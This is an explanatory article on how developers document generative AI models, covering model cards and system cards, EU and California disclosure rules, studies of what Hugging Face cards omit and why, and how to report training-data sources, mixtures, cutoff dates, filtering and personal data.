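# Documenting a Generative Model: Training Data, Evaluation, Intended Use and Limitations

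## What model documentation is and why generative models strain it

Model documentation is published material that describes a machine-learning model's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It ranges from a card of one or two pages to a report of several hundred. Most users had no part in building the model and can learn very little about its origins from the model itself, which they receive as a large file of numbers or use through a text box on a web page.

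The older formats were developed around classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as smiling and not smiling. A generative model produces new material, such as a letter, a picture or a piece of software, in response to a request. Its developers have to fill in much the same sections, and many have told interviewers that they do not know how to do so accurately.

### From pre-training to release

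A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In pre-training, developers start with random parameters, the numbers inside the model, and adjust them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. They usually do this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all tokens of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. The loss does not depend on where the text came from, whether its author agreed to its use or whether it was true, so developers have to record those things separately, preferably at the time.

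Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *Model Documentation Form*, a template for developers who supply general-purpose models in the EU, includes an example description of a model trained with one pass over a large pre-training corpus, then fine-tuned with ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. The preference dataset is tiny by comparison but may influence how the model answers people more than the corpus does, which a list of sources ranked by size would hide.

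Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model, usually a larger one. It complicates provenance, the record of where training data came from and on what terms, because the immediate source is a model with its own training data.

Developers release models in two main ways. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them. With an online service, users send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can add filters around the model or replace it without users having to download anything. The release method even affects how documentation identifies the model. As evidence of authenticity, the Form suggests a secure hash (a digital fingerprint) for distributed files and a web address for a service.

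A hypothetical team of three fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters to draft a housing association's replies to its tenants. The team trains it on 40,000 of the association's past letters and 20,000 synthetic letters, which were written by a model. Because the team did none of the pre-training, it depends on what the base model's developer chose to publish about the earlier stages. The synthetic letters also carry over habits from whatever model produced them.

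### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it performs under different test conditions. These datasheets cover only the data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card as a companion document for the trained model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019.

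Mitchell and colleagues were responding to a series of failures that came to light only after companies had put models into use. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Because an average error rate hides that kind of failure, Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race together.

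Their card has nine sections. The first two are model details and intended use. The intended use section also lists out-of-scope uses, as a warning label would; one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The next four sections set up the measurements: factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data and training data. The last three are quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. According to the outline, developers may be unable to provide the training data information in practice, but they should give at least some detail on how the data is distributed. Both worked examples are classifiers, one for smiling faces and one for toxic comments.

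Two longer formats have since developed alongside the card. A technical report resembles a research paper and focuses on how developers built the model and how it scored. A system card describes a deployed model and its safeguards, and mostly covers capability and safety tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for an image generator, discusses the "safety stack", the layers of protection around the model, within its first two paragraphs, which is typical of the format. Developers use these names loosely, so a document's contents are a better guide than its title.

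### Who reads them

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader, from machine-learning practitioners to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a model card to pursue remedies. The demands on a generative model's documentation conflict more than that list suggests. A downstream developer, who builds a product on the model, needs the exact version, the licence and enough detail about known failures to design around them. A buyer wants to know whether the model will work on tasks like their own, and who is responsible if it doesn't. Regulators need evidence they can check against a legal duty, and can accept it in confidence. Rights holders, such as authors and publishers, need to know whether a particular work is in the training data and on what terms, which "publicly available web data" does not reveal. Researchers want enough of the evaluation setup (the prompts, tools,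 number of attempts and scoring code) to run the test again.

One document is unlikely to serve all its readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue this from their experience of corporate sustainability reporting. Benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but will mean little to most investors or policymakers, and some readers care about the model, others about the whole system or the company. Both authors have a professional interest in the subject, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope has the Partnership as a client. But the EU's Form also supports their point, since it has separate columns for different recipients.

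### What a classifier's card can pin down

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms have long matched uploads against digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. A classifier estimates whether an image with no fingerprint on file is also CSAM. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any such classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and was OpenAI's partner at the launch, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat, but the card's contents support much of it.

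The task is fixed and the card defines a fixed set of categories, so recall and precision give most of the information. Recall is the share of true CSAM images that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that truly are CSAM. OpenAI's breakdown of the results by estimated age, race and sex revealed a serious gap in recall. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the positive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Margaret Mitchell, first author of the model card paper, is one of the colleagues. The racial tags are rough, and the test set may not resemble the images platforms encounter, but a safety team can still act on the gap by moving the detection threshold or sending more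 images to human reviewers.

Even here, precision needs careful interpretation. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision on a test set can look very different on real traffic. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a classifier catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand. On a test set that is half true cases, its precision is 99.9%. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 is a true case, about 0.9% of its flags are correct. The classifier is the same in both settings, and anyone who knows the share of true cases can convert one figure into the other.

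There is no such conversion for the housing team's model. If a tenant writes about damp in a bedroom, a hundred different replies would be acceptable. A bad reply might promise a repair date that nobody has set, misstate the tenant's rights, or be accurate but written in a tone that prompts a complaint. To calculate an error rate, someone has to decide which of these count as errors and who judges them, and two careful judges will sometimes disagree. The same letter can also produce a different draft on the next run, or after a small change to the instructions. Breaking results down by group is ambiguous too, because the relevant group might be the tenants who write, the languages they write in or the neighbours they write about.

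A generative model also has no fixed task, which makes it harder to document. The model that drafts the letters can still write poems or offer medical advice, because its base model could, and no test set covers everything people might request. The list of failures worth testing grows as models improve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card describes the model's greater realism as the new safety challenge, because without safeguards it could allow more convincing deepfakes than the previous model could.

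Developers can narrow a generative model to one job and then measure that job much as they would measure a classifier. OpenAI has nearly done this. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes open-weight models, derived from its earlier gpt-oss models, that OpenAI recommends for classifying content against a policy the user supplies. Chat is not an intended use, but OpenAI ran safety tests in chat settings anyway, because anyone who downloads an open model can use it to chat. A narrow purpose makes measurement easier, and the housing team should take advantage of that. But once the weights are public, the developer can only recommend a purpose, and the documentation has to allow for people who ignore the recommendation.

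### What the law requires in December 2026

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties, and following it is one way to demonstrate compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025). Under the timetable in Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and gains it for models already on the market in August 2027.

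Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to documenting every item in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They must keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after that date. They have to publish very little of it. Downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, receive the parts intended for them without having to ask. The AI Office must submit a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and national authorities must request documentation through the AI Office. The Commission encourages signatories to consider publishing more.

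| Item in the Form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base models, if any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source (web crawling, user data, synthetic data and so on) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and processing of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
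| Measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The Form has no fields for evaluation results or limitations. A downstream provider who needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations can request further information, and signatories must normally supply it within 14 days. A different chapter of the Code sets extra documentation duties for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and far-reaching ones.

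California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires public documents and focuses mainly on catastrophic risk. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Before or at release, the developer must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more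 than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model helps with a biological weapon. A system card or model card that contains the required items satisfies the law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

Implementation is at an early stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written in November, treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question, and the act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have enacted comparable laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

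Intended use is the only one of the four parts of a model's documentation that both the Form and the Californian report cover for every model in their scope. SB 53 has no item for training data. The EU's separate public training summary and another Californian law, AB 2013, cover that instead. Neither the Form nor the Californian report covers ordinary failures, such as a confidently wrong answer to a tenant.

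The housing team's model is far below SB 53's compute threshold. If its base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, and fine-tuning on 60,000 letters adds almost nothing. In the EU, if a developer fine-tunes a model extensively enough to become the provider of a new general-purpose model, they have to document only the modification. The Code's documentation measures also exempt models under a qualifying free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. If the team's base model has such a licence, its developer does not have to give them the information that a customer building on a closed model would receive, and they will have to work from whatever model card came with the download.

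## What developers leave out, and the reasons they give

The housing team knows its base model only through the model card, so what such cards usually contain matters to them. Several research groups have counted what the cards include, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and another group has asked developers why they leave things out. The counts differ, sometimes widely, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted.

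### What the counts found

The oldest large count of model cards on the site uses data from October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories and found cards in 32,111 of them, about 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

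Many of those sections were thin. Only about a third of the training sections, or roughly a quarter of all cards, discussed the training data. Training sections often covered settings such as batch size instead. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described the model's function and 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses.

More recent cards seem fuller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or omitted it. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% included something on safety evaluation and about 60% something on out-of-scope use. Cards often mentioned limitations but rarely discussed them in depth. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards more closely and found a similar pattern. All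 ten explained the quality of the data, training or results. Four of the five cards that earlier researchers had praised assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five that were trending on the site in early 2025.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest and newest count, covering 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of what a model consists of and what its developer has documented, adapted from the inventories that software companies keep for security. The researchers generated one for each model with a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, and counted how often the tool filled each field. Datasets appeared in 39.35% of the records, technical limitations in 16.74%, a safety risk assessment in 9.76% and intended use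 in none.

Big companies usually publish longer documents, and not only on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 indicators, each for a particular disclosure, such as the five largest sources of licensed data. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average company met about nine of the 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, mainly data and computing power, and Midjourney and Mistral met none.

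The average in the 2024 edition was 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. I would not put much weight on the size of that fall, because they kept only nine indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones, made several others stricter and scored a different set of companies. Some individual changes are more informative. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and the number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to seven.

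### Why the counts differ

Evaluation is the clearest example of the problem. Liang and colleagues found evaluation information in 15.4% of cards, Mamirov and colleagues found it in more than 90%, and the records that Erfan and colleagues generated contain no metrics.

Part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as evaluation. A keyword search finds only sections with recognisable headings, whereas someone grading content can presumably credit a table of scores under any heading. Mamirov and colleagues found 52 different names for evaluation sections and 97 for usage sections, so any fixed list of keywords will miss some. Their 100 cards may also be more typical of the site's popular models than of the site as a whole.

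The groups also counted different things. The 2022 figures are shares of cards, so they leave out the majority of models, which had none. The 2026 figures are shares of all the models studied, with or without a card, and 84% of those models generate text. With such different populations and methods, the similarity between the two figures for limitations, 17.4% and 16.74%, could easily be a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that nothing changed in four years. The index is even harder to compare, because it measures companies, draws on everything they publish, and gives no point for a disclosure that is too vague.

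### Testing the zeros for intended use

Several features of the data make the 2026 figure for intended use doubtful. It implies that none of the developers of nearly 98,000 models stated what their model was for.

An exact zero is odd in a sample this large. Other very rare items do appear, with energy consumption in 19 records and an application domain in four. If just one card in 10,000 had included an intended use in a form the tool could extract, about ten records should contain one. Six other fields in the model card category are also at zero, including "metric" and "information about training". Yet the same records do contain information about training, with datasets listed for 39.35% of models and hyperparameters, the settings that control training, for 25.40%. The 269 highest-scoring records, many of them for versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, have no intended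 use either.

The other counts contradict the zero. Liang and colleagues found enough sections on uses to sort them by theme, and Mamirov and colleagues found out-of-scope uses in about 60 of their 100 cards.

Erfan and colleagues checked 100 records by hand, but they compared their own dataset with the reports that the tool had produced. That would catch copying errors but not a field that the tool never fills, because the field would be empty in both. Checking for that would require reading a random sample of the cards themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. OWASP, which makes the tool, notes that much of the information on Hugging Face is unstructured, and its *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks and automated extraction as work in progress. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, had similar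 trouble with unstandardised cards when they tried a comparable tool on 312 models.

The zeros almost certainly come from the tool, so they don't show how many developers state an intended use. They also cast some doubt on the study's other low figures, since a tool that misses one section entirely may often miss others. The high figures can also mislead. The description field contains text in 99.99% of records, but in all but 211 of them the text is a placeholder.

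### What 17 developers said

Before generative models became dominant, researchers mostly attributed poor documentation to how organisations work. Heger and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to decide on a document's scope, audience and level of detail, and Chang and Custis found weak incentives and little support from management. An expert interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that cards are uninformative because developers find them difficult to make. In a laboratory study, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), participants without a special tool spent considerable time comparing the notes in their code with the model card. These findings suggest that developers have the facts but lack the time, guidance or support to write them up.

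Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating Uncertainties* that developers of generative models often lack the facts as well. They interviewed 17 people in the US and the EU who had documented such models on Hugging Face or GitHub, a site for sharing code. Most had fine-tuned existing models, and two had worked on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. They worked in companies, in universities or on their own. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes, and nine of the developers also let the researchers analyse their published documents.

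The first author labelled passages in every transcript. The group then discussed the labels, combined 131 initial themes into nine broader ones and then three, and looked for the same themes in the documents. In reflexive thematic analysis, the method they used, researchers reach a shared reading through discussion and do not calculate how often independent coders agree. The three final themes are therefore an interpretation, and the study does not estimate how common each view is.

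Each theme is a kind of uncertainty. Normative and epistemic uncertainty is about what a document should contain and what anyone can know about the model. Methodological uncertainty is about how to measure a property and report the result. Ecosystemic uncertainty is about who should document a model when one organisation trains it, another modifies it and a third deploys it. A single gap in a card often involved more than one kind.

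**Training data.** One developer had used copyrighted material and feared legal trouble from distributing it. Developers in that position sometimes published the size of a dataset but withheld details that might reveal a violation. Another worried that releasing a dataset would help competitors build a rival product, and described withdrawing data once the company realised that others could make money from it. A third needed a vice-president's approval to publish a dataset. Tang and colleagues class these cases as uncertainty about how much to disclose, but the developers seem to me to know their data well enough and to be unsure mainly about the consequences of describing it.

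One developer left standard benchmark results out of the card for a story-writing model because no good benchmark existed for storytelling, and results from a test of mathematical question answering would not help a writer. This is the clearest case of an omission caused by a real gap in knowledge. The developer instead gave successive versions the same prompt and judged whether the output had improved. Others published general scores that they did not fully trust, because they thought these could at least separate a very bad model from a good one. A foundation model developer complained that competitors reported scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, under only the looser of its two scoring rules, which made a fair comparison difficult.

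Convenience also affected what developers measured and documented. The developer of a model that handles images and text measured bias with FairFace, an established test, because it was easy to add to the code and other teams had used it. The same developer did not measure hallucinations (fluent but false output), having rarely seen companies use a benchmark for them. Another would choose whichever property was "the easiest and most quantifiable to document", and considered toxicity and bias far too hard because they vary between cultures, but Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have ways to measure both across cultures.

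**Intended use.** One developer had found it easy to define the proper use of an earlier model, a classifier that detected empathy in text, but a language model had too many possible uses. Predicting misuse was guesswork because anyone could download the model. The developer tried testing it with colleagues, then asked the company's lawyers, who knew of misuses the team had not thought of. Another team took a shortcut and pasted the same disclaimer into every card, to make clear that it only supplied the files and accepted no liability. The storytelling developer wanted a broad licence that disclaims all responsibility, and doubted that documentation could prevent abuse anyway.

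**Limitations.** A university developer documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. The team knew its model hallucinated and wanted to state how often and in what way, but it had no systematic process for finding out, so it could only publish a general warning. The team behind the image-and-text model had help from its organisation's ethics department, which tried to provoke harmful output and helped write the section on risks, the only part of the card the developers did not write themselves. Readers told the team the section was good but unnecessary.

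Other developers gave commercial reasons. One asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another, at a start-up that sells efficient models, thought measuring hallucinations and bias was technically possible, but the company had decided to deal with efficiency first.

Some of these developers also disliked reading long cards. One said they take too long to read. The storytelling developer's users preferred to ask questions in a chat channel.

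The study has clear limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The sample is small, and the participants volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care more about it than most developers do. They all published on open platforms, so the findings have little bearing on companies that offer closed models. The researchers did not interview readers of the documents. They also did not look closely at incentives and hierarchy within teams, which affects how far their conclusion applies. It is also easier to tell an interviewer "we could not measure it" than "we preferred not to", although several participants did say the second.

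### Cannot know, or no reason to tell

Developers might leave information out because they cannot know it, or because they gain nothing by disclosing it. If ignorance is the main cause, gaps in the documentation should be largest where measurement is hardest, and developers of similar models should have similar gaps. If the main cause is incentives, the largest gaps should be where disclosure could harm the developer, and developers should disclose more when asked.

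The index's results suggest that developers leave out information about training data more because of incentives than because they lack it. Companies are most secretive about their data and computing power, and a developer that trained a model itself must know a good deal about both. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met three at most. I doubt that IBM knows that much more about its own work than they know about theirs.

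Companies also disclose more when asked. After Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures and gained 9.71 points. Some of that gain probably came from companies pointing to pages the team had missed. But in the 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which they could evidently have released earlier.

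The reasons companies gave for refusing to take part also seem to reflect priorities more than ignorance. One replied that its team was too busy. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Google, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Mamirov and colleagues offer a similar conjecture, blaming the cost of documentation, the fear of helping competitors and the lack of anyone to hold developers to account.

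An experiment by Liang and colleagues bears on both explanations for small developers. A Hugging Face employee, who was a co-author, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes and averaged nearly 600 words. The employee had presumably not built the models, so writing a fairly full card did not require inside knowledge. Developers' lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain why those cards were missing or short, though it might still explain why a card lacks a measured error rate, which takes longer than 40 minutes to produce.

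The researchers tested whether better cards attract users, with mixed results. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards, and used 92 similar models as a control group. In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). In the first batch, of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the cards were added in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022, so the holiday on 24 November fell within the three weeks after both batches, and it affected the control group too.

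More recent data show the same association but don't establish its cause. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and found a median card length of 451 words among the most downloaded tenth, against 234 among the bottom 80%. Longer cards may attract users, or successful teams may have more time to write. Either way, length is a poor measure of candour, because a card can gain 200 words of sample code without mentioning any failures. Developers who want downloads have some reason to write longer cards but no clear reason to disclose weaknesses in them.

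The evidence that developers leave information out because they don't have it is strongest for evaluation and limitations. The storytelling developer had good reason to show that the model wrote well, but no accepted way to do it. The university team wanted to report its model's hallucination rate but could not. In one of the most thorough documents in the interview study, the developers wrote that they knew too little about the composition of the models they had built on to trace inherited limitations. None of the 13 large companies, including IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which is hard to explain by secrecy alone.

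The two explanations overlap, because developers could find out much of what they "cannot know" if the work were cheaper or somebody paid for it. The image-and-text team could describe its model's risks because its employer paid an ethics department to look for them. In the 2026 records, technical limitations appear for 49.04% of models with both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, and for 7.16% of models with neither. Perhaps developers who write papers know more about their models, or perhaps they had already written the limitations down for another purpose. Automation also makes disclosure easier. In 2022 only 2% of cards covered environmental impact, and software had written about 85% of those sections as a by-product of training the model.

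I think developers leave out training data details mostly because of incentives, except where the data was inherited through a base model, and that ignorance and incentives both contribute to the gaps in evaluation and limitations. Intended use is harder to judge. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but developers can still name the uses they designed for and tested, so a boilerplate disclaimer isn't justified.

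Readers usually cannot tell from an empty section which explanation applies, but the writer can tell them in a sentence. In the index, Wan and colleagues now award the point to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names the party it depends on to get it, such as the cloud provider that would know a training run's energy use. The housing team could write that the base model's developer has not published its data sources, that the tenants' letters are too private to release, and that nobody has yet measured how often the drafts promise a repair date that does not exist. A buyer would then know to ask the base model's developer about its data sources, and to ask the housing team to test the drafts before anyone sends them to tenants.

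## Describing what the training data contains

A full account of training data covers sources, size, training mixture, languages, dates, filtering, personal data, synthetic data and licences. Developers can record nearly all of this with little effort while they prepare the data, but much of it is very hard to reconstruct later. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents software that links each record in a dataset to the raw material behind it, and lists as a limitation that users cannot add these links to an existing dataset.

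The reports on two recent families of language models show how much developers can document. Both families are fully open, meaning the developers released the weights and either the training data or the code to rebuild it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and their partners. Even these reports contain some ambiguous or conflicting figures.

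### Sources, size and training mixture

For each source, developers should record its name, its version or snapshot date, where they got it and who collected it. "Web data" is too vague to check. Olmo 3's web text comes from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Its academic PDFs come from the Allen Institute for AI's own crawler, which did not bypass paywalls and identified itself as AI2Bot, so a site owner could look for its visits in old server logs.

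The measured size of a data source depends on the unit. Academic PDFs make up about 2% of the documents in Olmo 3's main training data but 13.6% of the tokens, because they are long. Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, so the entry should name the tokeniser.

The training mixture is each source's share of the tokens processed in training, counting repeats, which can differ greatly from its share of the stored data. If source *i* has *n* tokens and the model trains on each of them *r* times on average, its share is *n* × *r* divided by the sum of *n* × *r* over all sources. Suppose a developer stores 900 billion tokens of web text and 100 billion tokens of code, and trains on the web text once and the code three times. Code is 10% of the stored data but 25% of the training mixture, because the model trains on 300 billion code tokens and 900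 billion web tokens. A card that lists "10% code" without specifying whether this is a share of the stored data or the training mixture could mislead a buyer who wants a coding model.

Olmo 3 is a real case of the same effect:

| Source in Olmo 3's main training stage | Tokens stored | Tokens seen | Share stored | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 87% | 76% |
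| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 10% | 14% |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Even the share seen in training is an average, which doesn't show how often the model saw particular pages. Ettinger and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and repeated the best ones. In their illustration of the method, they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. Readers need the sampling settings as well as the table to work out how often the model saw a particular kind of page.

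Mixtures also change during training. The Apertus team used five stages, with more mathematics and code towards the end. The sources it lists for stage 1 total about 8.6 trillion tokens, but the stage lasted only 5 trillion. The team warns readers that the list gives the tokens available, not the tokens used. The smaller Apertus model stayed in stage 1 until 7 trillion tokens and then skipped stage 2, so a single mixture table for "Apertus" would be wrong for one of the two models.

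Developers should save the sampling settings and a log of what each run consumed. The training mixes that the Olmo team released are reconstructions of what its runs sampled. The team's table lists 526 million code documents in the mix, although the stored pool had only 167 million. That count seems to include repeats, yet a footnote describes the documents as unique. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report about 3.8 million Apertus fine-tuning examples in the text but 4.18 million in the table. Mistakes like these are likely when people copy numbers into a long report by hand. A script that builds the tables from the final settings would avoid most of them.

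### Languages and dates

The number of languages in the training data is a poor guide to how well a model will handle any one of them. Apertus's pre-training data covers 1,811 languages, but about 60% of it is English, and the amount of text drops quickly after the largest languages. The developers also filtered the data unevenly, applying quality filters to 20 languages besides English and toxicity filters to nine languages in total. The language entry should therefore give the number of tokens per language, the tool used to identify languages, and the filters applied to each language.

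Documentation needs to give a separate cutoff date for each data source. Olmo 3's web pages run to 31 December 2024, mathematical web pages to September 2024, arXiv papers to April 2023 and Wikipedia text to March 2023. Giving only "December 2024" would have made the Wikipedia text seem 21 months more recent than it is.

A model's knowledge can be older than its reported cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. They measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lowest on the text the model predicts best. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, the best match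 was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. But the RedPajama models, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best matched versions from 2019.

The researchers had access to the training data and found two reasons a model's knowledge can be older than its cutoff date. New web crawls contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, also misses near-copies, so slightly different old versions outnumber the new one. A model with a 2025 cutoff might therefore still give tenants the rental rules from 2021.

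A model is not a reliable source for the cutoff date of its own training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with questions about dated events. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, but the test estimated that the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, and the model gave its own cutoff as September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a stated cutoff may cover only pre-training, while the human preference data may be more recent.

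Some developers now publish two cutoff dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* specification page lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", although both are June 2026. A smaller developer can at least give the last date of each source and of the fine-tuning data, and state whether anyone has measured the effective cutoff.

### Filtering

Filtering often shapes a dataset more than the choice of source does. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult content, repetitive text and non-English text left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A final pass cut repeated passages from within documents and left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original.

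Developers should record the rule or classifier used in each filtering step, its version, the threshold, and the number of documents before and after. These counts are easy to log at the time, but they are lost once someone deletes the intermediate files. Developers should also note any removal of benchmark questions, because it affects how readers should interpret the scores.

Words such as "high-quality" need a definition. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained on positive examples that included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit. Here, "high-quality" means similar to those examples, so a well-written legal notice might score badly.

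The Apertus team similarly documents the choices it made about opt-outs, rather than just stating that it respects them. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and developers who respect it usually apply the version in force on the day of the crawl. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead applied the January 2025 versions to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. They checked up to a million English and a million non-English domains, and kept the data when they could not find a file.

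### Personal data

Developers often write that they have removed personal data from a training set, but nobody can verify this by reading the whole set. At ten seconds per document, reading 10 billion documents would take nearly 28 million hours. Developers have to rely on automated detectors, which miss some personal data and flag some text that contains none.

Suppose that 0.1% of the 10 billion documents, or 10 million, contain sensitive data, and that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would find 9.5 million of the sensitive documents, miss 500,000, and wrongly flag 99.9 million of the 9.99 billion harmless ones. About 91% of its 109.4 million flags would be false. The developer could delete every flagged document and lose only 1.1% of the data, but the 500,000 missed documents would remain. Checking the flags by hand, at the same ten seconds each, would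 take about 300,000 hours.

A more accurate detector could still produce mostly false flags. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares recent detectors of personally identifiable information (PII) at a false-positive rate of 0.25% on chatbot conversations. If a detector kept that rate on web documents and had a recall of 95%, about 72% of its flags in the example would still be false. Measured recall also depends on the labels. On the same examples, the paper's own detector found 94.9% of driver's licence numbers under one set of labels and 59.8% under another.

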